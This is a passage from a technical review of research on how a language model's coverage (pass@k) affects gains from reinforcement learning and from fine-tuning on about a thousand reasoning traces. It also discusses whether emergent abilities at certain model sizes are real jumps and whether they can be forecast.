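At a success rate of 0.1%, a batch of 128 problems with eight attempts each contains about one group with a correct answer. Low coverage therefore makes this kind of training slow and expensive even when it is still possible.

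An average score can hide whether a model sometimes solves the problems it usually fails. Suppose model A solves 10% of problems on every attempt and never solves the rest, while model B has a 10% chance of solving any problem on each attempt. Both have a pass@1 of 10%, but with 29 attempts per problem, A still solves 10% of them and B solves about 95%. Reinforcement learning that compares eight attempts at the same problem gets no signal from A, because its attempts either all succeed or all fail. More than half of B's groups of eight contain a success.

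The same calculation shows that a few failures don't prove a model can't solve a problem. A model that fails eight times in a row may still have a success rate of up to 31%, at the 95% confidence level. Ruling out a success rate of 0.1% takes 2,995 failures in a row.

### The cost of searching from a weak start

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, prove that poor coverage is costly even for algorithms that search deliberately. They write π_ref for the starting model and π* for the best model that training could reach. "Best" means the highest average reward after subtracting a penalty for moving away from the starting model, whose strength is β. The coverage coefficient is

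C_cov = max over x and y of π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)

where x is a prompt and y a complete response. If π* nearly always gives a correct response that π_ref gives once in a thousand attempts, C_cov is about 1,000. It is roughly the number of samples needed to find a good response by chance, so a high value means poor coverage.

The theorem concerns any algorithm that works on every task with a C_cov of at most C. For some of these tasks, the algorithm must either get grades for at least an eighth of all possible responses, which is hopeless for text, or generate at least

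T_comp ≥ constant × min{ C, e^(1/(2β)), e^(β²d/2) }

samples. In the proof, a single hidden response earns a high reward. The algorithm can sample until it happens to find that response, or try out settings of the model's d adjustable weights until one makes the response likely. The number of settings to try grows exponentially with d.

The theorem applies to a simple family of models:

π_θ(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(⟨θ, φ(x, y)⟩ / β)

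Here φ(x, y) is a fixed list of d features of the response, and training changes only the weights θ. One example is a language model with every layer frozen except the last. Foster and colleagues also assume that the best model belongs to the family, that rewards and weights are bounded, and that the algorithm can learn about responses only by sampling them. The result describes the worst case, so a real mathematics problem may be easier.

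The penalty also weakens the guarantee. With β = 0.1, C_cov can't exceed e¹⁰, about 22,000, because keeping the model near its starting point limits how much more probable it can make any response. Even at that maximum, with at least 1,000 features, the proven minimum is about 148 samples times the constant.

Training does not have to require more graded responses when coverage is poor. XPO, an existing algorithm that favors unfamiliar responses, needs roughly d²/ε² grades to come within ε of the best model, whatever the coverage. But no one knows how to compute its updates efficiently. Foster and colleagues propose SpannerSampling, which samples many responses from the starting model and uses grades mainly for those with new features. It needs few grades, and the computation it requires grows polynomially with C_cov. Even after training, producing one answer may take around C_cov samples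 from the starting model.

Searching one step at a time can take much less computation. If a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it writes a fully correct solution about once in 1,024 attempts. If it could check each step before continuing, it would need about 20 single-step attempts on average. Foster and colleagues prove a similar advantage under the added assumption that a model of their simple type can represent the best policy token by token.

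### How pre-training creates coverage

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, study how next-token training produces coverage. Instead of the single worst ratio, they use a coverage profile:

Cov_N(π ‖ π̂) = probability that π(y | x) / π̂(y | x) ≥ N

Here π̂ is the trained model, π is the distribution it should cover, and y is a response drawn from π. Cov_N is the share of responses from π that are at least N times less likely under π̂ than under π, so a lower value is better.

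The connection to pass@k is clearest when each problem has one correct solution, which the target always gives and the model gives with probability p. The ratio is then 1/p, and Cov_N is the share of problems that the model solves, on average, at most once in N attempts. A problem at this limit has a pass@N of about 63% when N is large.

Best-of-N sampling draws N attempts from a model and keeps the one that a perfect checker rates best. For right-or-wrong answers, its score is pass@N. Chen and colleagues prove that with a number of attempts proportional to N, this score falls short of the target's score by Cov_N, up to constant factors. In this sense, good coverage (a small Cov_N) is both necessary and sufficient for best-of-N to work.

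Their main theorem concerns the model that gives the highest probability to n training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, it satisfies

Cov_N(π̂) ≲ (1 / log N) · min over ε of { log M(ε)/n + ε } + (log M(c · log N) + log(1/δ)) / n

where c is a constant, ≲ leaves out constant factors, and M(ε) is the number of models needed to approximate every model in the chosen class to within ε in log-probability. A richer class has a larger M and needs more data. More training examples improve coverage, and so does allowing more attempts. The length of the responses doesn't appear explicitly in the bound.

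The usual measure of pre-training, cross-entropy loss, adds up errors over the whole response. A guarantee based on this loss requires about exp(KL/ε) attempts to keep the shortfall below ε, where KL is the model's divergence from the data over a complete response. With a divergence of 2 and a shortfall of 10%, this is about 485 million attempts. In experiments on a graph task, Chen and colleagues found that divergence kept falling during training while coverage sometimes got worse. For large N, coverage predicted pass@N better than divergence did. Yandex also found that loss on held-out text poorly predicted how its models would rank on benchmarks.

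The theorem assumes that N is at least 8, that the model class can represent the data distribution exactly, and that training finds the best fit. It also assumes that the mix of prompts is the same in pre-training and later use. Most importantly, the data must contain examples of the task. If good responses make up 10% of the data's answers to a prompt, the possible shortfall is ten times as large as if all of them were good. This fits the controlled pre-training experiments, where reinforcement learning worked after 1% exposure to a context but failed after 0.1%.

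Chen and colleagues do not establish what reinforcement learning needs at a minimum. Best-of-N only selects among samples from a fixed model, whereas reinforcement learning changes the model during training, so success on easy problems could raise the success rate on harder ones that the starting model almost never solved.

### Solutions that a teacher supplies

Supervised fine-tuning avoids the search for a correct solution. If a student model would find a solution once in a million attempts, reinforcement learning needs about three million samples for a 95% chance of sampling it at least once. In supervised fine-tuning, a teacher can provide the solution, and training on it directly raises the probability that the student produces it.

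Foster and colleagues' lower bound doesn't apply to LIMO or s1, because the student never has to find a correct solution by itself. The π_ref in their theorem can be a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning, so the bound applies to reinforcement learning done afterwards.

Chen and colleagues' theorem covers supervised fine-tuning because fine-tuning, like pre-training, maximizes the probability of given text. But the bound depends on the richness of the model class and the number of examples, not on what the starting weights already contain. With billions of parameters and 800 traces, the bound is far too loose to predict whether training will help.

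Coverage may still matter for fine-tuning, but of individual steps rather than whole solutions. A student might give each step of a teacher's solution a reasonable probability and yet almost never produce all the steps together. Training then only has to make each step somewhat more likely. A student that gives the individual steps low probability has much more to learn. Neither theory establishes how probable the steps must be for fine-tuning on a thousand traces to work.

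Phi-4-Mini's results are a reason not to use pass@1 as a substitute for coverage, the share of problems a model solves at least once in many attempts. Phi-4-Mini started out about as accurate as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct but responded much worse to fine-tuning on the s1 data. The two models may have differed in coverage despite similar average accuracy, or fine-tuning may damage one more easily than the other.

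### Which problems a thousand traces unlock

In *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) separated the AIME 2024 problems by difficulty. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct for five passes on DeepSeek-R1's solutions to various numbers of problems, then had it attempt each test problem eight times. The last column shows OpenThinker2, a public model that others trained on about a million traces, starting from the same model.

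| Difficulty (number of problems) | Untreated | 100 traces | 1,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 | About 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 71.9 | 40.6 | 98.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Medium (10) | 13.8 | 8.8 | 93.4 | 92.5 | 97.5 | 97.5 |
| Hard (12) | 1.0 | 0.0 | 28.4 | 38.5 | 52.1 | 64.6 |
| Extremely hard (4) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| All (30) | 14.6 | 8.3 | 55.7 | 59.6 | 66.7 | 71.7 |

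Improvement depended on how often the untreated model already solved a problem, as coverage would predict. A thousand traces were almost enough for problems it solved 14% of the time. Problems it solved 1% of the time improved much less and continued to benefit from more data. Problems it never solved hardly changed.

This evidence is partly circular. Sun and colleagues defined a problem as easy if the model solved it more than half the time without fine-tuning, and as medium if the model did so after small-scale fine-tuning. A large gain on the medium problems was therefore built into the definition, although the later runs used new training sets and reached about 90% rather than just over half.

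The length and source of the reasoning traces mattered more than their subject. Training on at least 500 DeepSeek-R1 traces of normal or greater length brought accuracy on the medium problems to about 90%, whether the traces covered algebra, geometry or puzzles. Short traces did worse, and so did traces from Google's Gemini. We would expect this pattern if the training drew out mathematics the model already knew.

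The hard problems require many steps in a row. On one geometry problem, the released LIMO model solved four subproblems with success rates of 100%, 87.5%, 87.5% and 25%. These rates multiply to 19%, and the model solved the whole problem in one of eight attempts. QwQ-32B, a model with much more post-training, solved the last subproblem 87.5% of the time and the whole problem 75% of the time. One unreliable step can therefore make a model fail most attempts at a problem, even if it usually gets the other steps right.

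Even the teacher, DeepSeek-R1, succeeded in only 9.4% of its attempts at the extremely hard problems. On a problem about colouring the corners of an octagon, it kept applying an unsuitable counting method, although it could solve one of the subcases when asked separately. Fine-tuning on a teacher's traces can give the student solutions it would never sample itself, but probably not methods that the teacher rarely uses.

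Before fine-tuning, the model solved 33.3% of the problems at least once in eight attempts. With 2,000 traces, that share was 83%, and it was still 83% with 10,000. The average score rose from 59.6 to 66.7 over the same range, so the additional data mostly made the model more reliable. Eight attempts per problem are too few to tell whether fine-tuning made new problems solvable or made very rare successes common.

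Sun and colleagues also argue that a 32B model trained on a thousand traces can solve as many problems as DeepSeek-R1, since both reach 90%. But the 32B model had 32 attempts per problem, while DeepSeek-R1 had eight. The 32B model also reached 90% only when trained on geometry, the best of the eight training subjects.

### From 100 examples to 2,000

In Sun and colleagues' experiment, training on 100 traces lowered the average score from 14.6 to 8.3, while training on 200 raised it to 31.3. The smallest helpful training set for this recipe was therefore between 100 and 200 traces. The 100-trace run had only about 16 weight updates, so it may have stopped during an early dip like the one a Qwen2.5-14B base model showed in its first 20 training steps. More passes over the same 100 traces might have given a better result.

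Ye and colleagues ran a similar sweep for LIMO, also on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They took the top 400, 800 and so on from their ranked pool of problems.

| LIMO examples | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.5 | 79.4 |
| 400 | 57.5 | 94.8 |
| 800 | 63.3 | 95.6 |
| 1,200 | 64.2 | 95.4 |
| 2,000 | 69.6 | 95.8 |

(The scores for 1,200 follow from reported differences.)

The first 400 examples account for 41 of the 53 points gained on AIME. Ye and colleagues describe an early plateau after 800 examples, with the next 400 adding only 0.9 points. Scores on MATH-500 level off, but they were already close to the maximum. On AIME, doubling the data from 400 to 800 examples added 5.8 points, and going from 800 to 2,000 added another 6.3, or 4.8 per doubling. That looks more like the usual slow growth with data than a plateau, although each AIME score is based on only 120 attempts.

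The larger sets of examples also included lower-ranked traces, which may have reduced the benefit of adding data. Every run made 15 passes through its set, so the model received about 94 updates with 400 examples and 470 with 2,000. A fairer test of data size would keep the number of updates the same.

Sun and colleagues doubt that carefully selecting problems helps much. They gave a model an unfair advantage by training it on about 1,000 traces for problems similar to the AIME test problems, and it averaged 56.0. Training on a varied random set gave an average of 55.7, and training on a set chosen to be dissimilar to the test problems gave 49.6. All three sets used correct solutions by DeepSeek-R1, so these results don't contradict LIMO's finding that solution quality matters.

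### A theory of small, hard training sets

Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025), in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, offer a mathematical account of when a small training set can beat a large one. In their model, each example is a random point x with a label of +1 or −1, depending on which side of a boundary it lies. Three vectors each define such a boundary:

- **The truth, w\*,** gives the correct labels for the test.
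- **The generator, w_g,** labels the training data. Its quality is ρ, the cosine of its angle to w\*, and its error rate is arccos(ρ)/π. A generator with ρ = 1 makes no mistakes, and one with ρ = 0.9 mislabels 14% of points.
- **The oracle, w_o,** selects which examples to keep. "Keep hard" selects points near the oracle's boundary, where |x · w_o| is small, and "keep easy" selects points far from it.

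A linear classifier is then trained on the selected examples. The theorem assumes a nearly perfect oracle that at least partly agrees with the generator, far more data than dimensions, and a fixed fraction of examples to keep. Under these assumptions, keeping the hard examples gives the lowest test error if the generator is nearly perfect, while keeping the easy ones gives the lowest error if the generator is flawed.

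This theorem is about which examples to keep. The evidence on how many to keep comes from theoretical curves that closely match simulations. Keeping a small set of hard examples worked best only when data was plentiful and the generator was strong. Otherwise, it was best to keep everything. Similarly, in an image classification experiment, keeping easy examples worked better when the generator had trained on 160,000 images, and keeping hard ones worked better when it had trained on 1.2 million.

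Dohmatob and colleagues apply this to language models by treating the starting model as the generator. They argue that Qwen2.5-32B is strong on most AIME problems, so about 1,000 hard examples are enough for a good average. On the hard problems it is weak, so scores keep rising with more data. Their figures for the average come from different experiments, which makes them difficult to compare:

| Training data | AIME 2024 score used for the argument | Other measurements |
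|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5, from Ye and colleagues | 26.7 (Muennighoff and colleagues), 14.6 (Sun and colleagues) |
| s1's 1,000 traces | 56.7 | 50.0 without forced extra reasoning |
| s1's full pool of 59,000 | 53.3 | – |
| OpenThoughts, 114,000 traces | 50.2, from Ye and colleagues' own training run | 64.2 for the public OpenThinker model (Sun and colleagues) |

The apparent advantage of training on 1,000 traces rather than 59,000 is a single AIME problem. The 1,000-trace model's score also includes forced extra reasoning, so the comparison is fair only if the 59,000-trace model's 53.3 does too. Sun and colleagues tested the public models under one set-up and got the opposite ranking from Ye and colleagues, with 64.2 for OpenThinker and 53.8 for LIMO. In Sun and colleagues' own runs, the average score rose by 11 points between 1,000 and 10,000 traces.

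The figures for the hard problems are more reliable. Dohmatob and colleagues report a rise from 1.0 to 35.4 with 2,000 examples and 52.1 with 10,000. Sun and colleagues list 38.5 for 2,000 examples in their results, but a gain mentioned in their text implies 35.4. The 38.5 is probably correct, because it agrees with their overall average of 59.6. The two figures differ by three successful attempts out of 96. The test also has four extremely hard problems, on which scores stayed at or near zero regardless of the amount of data.

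The data therefore show that a thousand examples capture most of the gain on medium problems, but not that a smaller set is better than a larger one of similar quality. The theory also fits the experiments poorly. Its generator produces the training labels, whereas the traces in LIMO and s1 came from other, stronger models. DeepSeek-R1 solves 78% of the hard problems, so a model trained on its traces has a fairly strong generator even there. The theory's classifier also starts with no prior knowledge, so the theory can't represent a pre-trained model's coverage. Coverage explains more directly why the results differ by difficulty.

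### Lucky guesses and unusable successes

A model can reach a correct final answer without correct reasoning, and a lucky guess becomes more likely with more attempts. Blind guessing on an AIME problem succeeds within 32 attempts 3% of the time and within 1,024 attempts 64% of the time. If partial reasoning narrows the answer to 20 equally likely values, guessing among them finds the right one within 32 attempts 81% of the time.

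Chen and colleagues distinguish coverage of a complete response from coverage of its final answer alone. Answer coverage is at least as high, and it is enough for best-of-N when only the answer matters. But it is weaker evidence that a model has an ability worth eliciting. Reinforcement learning that checks only final answers also rewards lucky guesses and may strengthen the faulty reasoning behind them. Checking the intermediate steps, as Zhang and colleagues did with their synthetic problems, gives a more trustworthy estimate of the model's ability.

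Even well-reasoned successes are of limited use if there is no way to identify them. Suppose a model gives the right answer 20% of the time, one particular wrong answer 30% of the time, and scattered wrong answers otherwise. Its pass@32 is 99.9%, but a majority vote over many attempts will almost always choose the wrong answer. Muennighoff and colleagues found that majority voting with the original Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct could not match the model trained on their thousand traces. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) finds that, on AIME problems from 1983 to 2024, a high-quality checker could substantially improve existing methods that use repeated attempts.

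A high pass@k may do little to distinguish current base models. On AIME 2026, Yandex's model and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base both solved 29 of 30 problems within 32 attempts, so any remaining difference there is in how often they succeed. On the programming test LiveCodeBench, their scores were close with eight attempts (82.9 and 82.1) but further apart with one (60.4 and 51.9).

Measured coverage can also be too low, because it depends on the prompt as well as the model. For instance, the near-zero scores of DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base without examples probably reflect both the prompt and the model's mathematical ability. A base model that appears to have no coverage may only need a prompt that shows how to begin.

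## Whether the limit is sharp and can be predicted

Studies of cheap elicitation methods often report a cut-off, such as failure below 3B parameters. The ability may really be absent below the cut-off and present above it, or it may improve gradually and only look abrupt because the test is coarse. Researchers can predict a gradual improvement by extrapolating from weaker models, but a real break would be hard to predict this way.

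The same dispute began earlier over scaling alone. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. By that definition, an emergent ability can't be predicted by extrapolating from smaller models.

### How all-or-nothing scoring can create a jump

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argue that many of these jumps come from the scoring. As with the errors that add up in long traces, an answer with L independent parts, each right with probability p, is completely right with probability pᴸ. For a ten-step calculation that counts only when every step is right, this gives:

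| Accuracy per step | Average number of correct steps | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6.0 | 0.6% |
| 80% | 8.0 | 10.7% |
| 85% | 8.5 | 19.7% |
| 90% | 9.0 | 34.9% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 59.9% |

When accuracy per step on ten-step problems rises from 80% to 95%, the all-or-nothing score rises by 49 points, while the average number of correct steps rises only from 8 to 9.5. A small test can make the change look even sharper. A model with 60% accuracy per step has an 83% chance of solving none of 30 such problems, and would then seem to lack the ability completely.

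Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, using four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. Under exact-match scoring, accuracy on longer answers jumped as model size increased. When they instead counted the wrong tokens in the same outputs, performance improved smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored better than chance on exact match. In BIG-Bench, the large task collection from which BIG-Bench Hard was drawn, over 92% of the abilities that earlier work had labelled emergent appeared under exact-match or all-or-nothing multiple-choice scoring.

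AIME has both problems, since it has only 30 questions and gives no credit for partial solutions. If every problem took 30 equally hard steps, the scores of the 3B and 32B Qwen2.5 models after LIMO (2.5% and 63.3%) would correspond to 88.4% and 98.5% accuracy per step. The smaller model could then do most of the reasoning but would make a mistake about every 9 steps, compared with every 66 for the larger one. That is still a large difference in ability, even if it develops gradually.

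The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) disputes that the jumps disappear under other metrics. It also objects to a separate part of the BIG-Bench analysis, which found possible jumps under at most 5 of 39 metrics. That part used a very strict test, counting a jump only if the total change in score was more than 100 times the typical change between neighbouring model sizes. The objection doesn't affect the 92% figure, which comes from labels assigned by hand.

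Scoring can exaggerate a gain, but it can't easily create one. If an answer takes L steps and each is independently correct with probability p, the whole answer is correct with probability pᴸ. When L is fixed, this rises only if p rises, so a higher score means more reliable steps. Training on long traces complicates this because it also changes L. Gains that appear only above a certain model size don't imply an abrupt change either. In the Qwen family, the advantage of long traces over short ones changes sign between 3B and 7B, but a smooth trend that passes through zero would produce the same result.

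### Jumps that remain under a continuous score

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same English and Chinese text and tested them throughout training. On MMLU, GSM8K and two similar Chinese tests, all three models stayed at chance until their pre-training loss (their average error in predicting the next token) fell to about 2.2. On MMLU and its Chinese counterpart, the jump remained when they measured the probability of the correct option instead of accuracy.

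Du and colleagues also found a weakness in one of the earlier counterexamples. Schaeffer and colleagues had removed the jumps in Google's LaMDA models by switching to the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options. In Du and colleagues' models, this score also improved before the threshold, but it got no better than 0.75, the value for giving each of four options 25%. A model can improve that far by becoming less confident in wrong answers.

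*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) also reports jumps in log-probability on MMLU and CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. But all of these tests are multiple-choice, and a model might improve suddenly on them when it learns to answer with a letter. Neither paper reports a continuous score for multi-step mathematics.

### Models of the same size that succeed or fail by chance

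Part of the disagreement may come from testing only one model at each size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained 200 small transformers at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights and the order of the training data. At many sizes, the models split into a group that could add the longer numbers and a group that mostly failed. The share of successful models rose gradually with size. A plot of one model per size could show either a steady improvement or a sudden jump, depending on the seeds.

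The split remained when Zhao and colleagues measured the largest loss on any token of the answer, so exact-match scoring had not created it. They also found a real minimum size. Models with one layer were perfect at the training lengths but never handled longer numbers, however wide the models were. Successful models first appeared at three layers, but success became the most common result only at larger sizes. A study with one run per size would therefore probably overestimate the minimum.

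Pre-training a large model many times would cost too much, so the researchers reset the last attention layer and the output layer of two Qwen2.5 base models and retrained each one 80 times. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the training data, the 0.5B models split into two groups. One group failed to answer in the multiple-choice format and scored near 0%, while the other scored 25% or above. The 1.5B models all scored around 25% or higher. Since random guessing would score 25%, the split has more to do with answer format than with knowledge or reasoning.

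Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the cause inside the models. They used Pythia, a public series of models with checkpoints saved throughout pre-training. They studied five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size. One task was to continue a repeated string. All ten models at each of the 160 and 410 million sizes succeeded, but some smaller models never did. In successful runs, the probability of the correct token rose abruptly between neighbouring checkpoints.

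These jumps coincided with changes in the attention heads, the parts of a transformer that determine which earlier tokens it uses. Several heads went from spreading their attention almost evenly to focusing on particular tokens, such as the previous one. Copying the attention patterns of 16 heads into the checkpoint just before the jump recovered most of the improvement. The rest of the earlier model could evidently do the task once its attention was on the right tokens.

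In separate experiments with artificial tasks, models with more heads learned such patterns more easily. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head gives a model another chance to find the right pattern, which could explain why larger models succeed more often. However, they chose the 16 heads for their effect on the answer, and the tasks were elementary. Competition mathematics may depend on many separate patterns, so many small jumps could add up to a smooth rise.

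### What one model per size can show

Suppose a recipe works in 30% of runs at 3B and 70% of runs at 7B. If a study runs it once at each size, there is a 49% chance that only the 7B model succeeds, which would look like a threshold between the two sizes. There is a 21% chance that both succeed, a 21% chance that both fail, and a 9% chance that only the 3B model succeeds. It would take nine failures in a row at 3B to rule out a 30% success rate at the 95% confidence level.

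Zhao and colleagues did not study fine-tuning on long reasoning traces. Results from this kind of fine-tuning might vary around an average rather than split into two groups, but the variation can still be large. Kajitsuka and colleagues' repeated distillation runs had standard deviations of up to 12.7 points.

Repeating the fine-tuning also doesn't show how much results vary by chance between pre-training runs. Researchers can fine-tune the released Qwen2.5-3B with many seeds, but they can't find out how the same model would have responded if it had been pre-trained a second time. Testing several model families helps somewhat, although families also differ in data and design. Luo and colleagues found losses in three families after training on 8,000 traces, so their result is better evidence than a single failure at 3B.

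### Forecasting the threshold by fine-tuning

Snell and colleagues tried to predict when an ability would appear, using only models that still performed at about chance level. They found that fine-tuning on a task moves the point of emergence to weaker models, and that more training data moves it further. Their forecast works backwards from this shift:

1. **Fine-tune weak models.** They took checkpoints from the pre-training of a 3B OpenLLaMA base model and fine-tuned each one on subsets of the task's training data. The smallest subsets often had a few hundred examples.
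2. **Find where improvement starts.** They fitted accuracy = A · max(E − L, 0) + B, where L is the pre-training loss and B is the score at chance. The curve is flat until the loss falls to E, then rises with slope A.
3. **Model the shift.** They let E depend on the number of fine-tuning examples D, using E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C, and fitted all the constants together.
4. **Extrapolate to prompting.** Setting D to the few examples in an ordinary prompt gives the loss at which a model should succeed without fine-tuning.

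The forecasts were checked against 7B and 13B models that had passed this point. In CoLA, one of the four tasks, the model judges whether a sentence is grammatical.

| Task | Error in the predicted loss (nats) | Largest lead, in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.041 | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 0.022 | 3.9 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.003 | 1.9 times |
| CoLA | 0.064 | 2.3 times |

(The errors are for forecasts from all the available 3B data. The lead compares the compute behind the weakest models that still gave a successful forecast with that of the first model to show the ability.)

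All four errors are below 0.1 nats, the paper's limit for a successful forecast, but the method is fragile. Without the three smallest subsets of fine-tuning data, the error rose to 0.99 on CommonsenseQA and 1.51 on CoLA. On CommonsenseQA, leaving out only the last checkpoint had almost the same effect. The researchers also had the larger models available when they developed the method. Their one forecast beyond existing models concerns APPS, a hard programming benchmark on which even the 70B LLaMA 2 model solves 0.16% of problems. They predict that LLaMA 2 would start to improve at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but no LLaMA 2 model of that size exists to test this.

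If an untreated model performs at chance, any real improvement over chance is a gain from fine-tuning, so E(D) is also the threshold for gains from fine-tuning on D examples. (Fine-tuning can also raise the score slightly in trivial ways, such as by teaching the model to always give the most common GSM8K answer, which scores 2.6%.) The threshold moved steadily as D grew. This fits Luo and colleagues' results, in which smaller Qwen models started to gain when the number of long traces increased.

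MMLU has no training set, so Snell and colleagues trained models on its test questions and evaluated them on its validation questions. Adding five examples to the prompt barely moved the point of emergence. Training a short prefix that acts like a prompt also had little effect on it, although the prefix helped models that had already passed that point. The smallest possible LoRA update moved it about as far as full fine-tuning did. Changing the weights may therefore help some models that prompting can't, but it is unclear whether this brings out a hidden ability or speeds up the learning of a new one.

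### Pre-training loss or parameter count

In Du and colleagues' experiments, models with the same pre-training loss performed about equally well, whatever their size. This also held for 28 smaller models trained on 33 to 500 billion tokens. Snell and colleagues found the same with 3B, 7B and 13B models, even after fine-tuning. A larger model did better because it reached a lower loss, and a smaller one could match it with more training.

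This explains why a size threshold goes out of date. For a fixed amount of training data, loss falls with the number of parameters N roughly as

L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

where L∞ is the part of the loss that no increase in size removes, and N₀ and α are constants. If an ability appears at loss η, the model needs at least N₀ · (η − L∞)^(−1/α) parameters. More or better data changes the constants and usually lowers the required size. Du and colleagues note that LLaMA-13B outperforms the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU after less training compute but more training tokens.

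Loss predicts well only among models with similar data and design. Loss values from models with different training sets or tokenizers are not comparable, and measuring them on the same text only partly fixes this. Snell and colleagues measured two versions of OpenLLaMA, which differ only in their training data, on the same web text. The newer version began to succeed on MMLU at a higher loss, so the older version's threshold would have been wrong for it. Loss is useful for comparing checkpoints from one training run, but it would not reliably predict whether a Llama or a Qwen model will respond better to a thousand traces.

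*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to reinforcement learning. In models trained on chess, pre-training loss was a good predictor of the score after a given amount of reinforcement learning. Models with more pre-training also improved faster, at a rate roughly proportional to the number of pre-training tokens. A 1B model trained on mathematics showed the same pattern.

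### What to measure before treatment

A model's current accuracy is the easiest measure to use, but it can be a misleading guide to accuracy after further training. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, fine-tuned hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters and then applied reinforcement learning. For Llama3-8B-Instruct, the score after fine-tuning explained only 43% of the variation in the final score. Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct scored highest before reinforcement learning when it was fine-tuned on the shortest examples, but after reinforcement learning that version scored well below one fine-tuned on randomly chosen examples.

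Two other measures explained up to 50 percentage points more of the variation. One was loss on held-out reasoning examples, which rises when fine-tuning repeats the same data too often. The other was pass@k with many attempts, the usual estimate of coverage. Kang and colleagues mainly compared differently fine-tuned versions of the same model, so the measures may be less reliable for choosing between unrelated models.

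*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) also recommends pass@k as a low-compute test before reinforcement learning. Across pre-training checkpoints, a higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally went with a higher pass@k afterward. Pass@k therefore helps predict the final level, but not necessarily the gain. In Zhang and colleagues' controlled experiments, reinforcement learning helped most when pre-training had included some fairly hard problems but not many. It then raised pass@128 on the hardest problems by more than 22 points, while models with more thorough pre-training gained only a little. Although a very low pass@k is a warning, a very high one may mean there is little left to gain.

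When pass@k is low, testing the individual steps can help to find the reason. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, proposes measuring both how often a model produces a complete solution and whether it can carry out each required skill separately:

| Complete solutions | Individual skills | Likely situation | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly common | Strong | The model has the ability but uses it unreliably | Ordinary reinforcement learning |
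| Rare | Strong | The model can't combine the skills | Examples of combined steps, easier problems first, or rewards for partial progress |
| Rare | Weak | Some skills are missing | More pre-training, or fine-tuning on the missing skills |
| Fairly common | Weak | The skill tests may be wrong, or the model may be using memory or a shortcut | Further checks |

If a model gets each of ten steps right 80% of the time and its errors are independent, it should produce a complete solution in 11% of attempts. A much lower rate would suggest that the model has trouble combining the steps. In Qu's experiments, some models could perform every skill but did not improve with reinforcement learning, because they never produced a complete solution during training. A modest number of examples that combined the skills made the same training effective. The evidence so far comes from artificial tasks and three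 small models, and real mathematics problems are harder to divide into separate skills.

None of these forecasting studies tests how well a model will respond to training on about a thousand long traces. Because such training takes so little compute, it can be tried directly, which is more reliable than forecasting and may not take much more compute. LIMO's training took only about 190 updates, while measuring pass@128 on MATH-500 requires generating 64,000 solutions. A useful trial would score the original model under the same conditions, then repeat the training with several seeds, learning rates and numbers of updates, since a single failed run may reflect an unlucky seed, a poor setting or a dip early in training.
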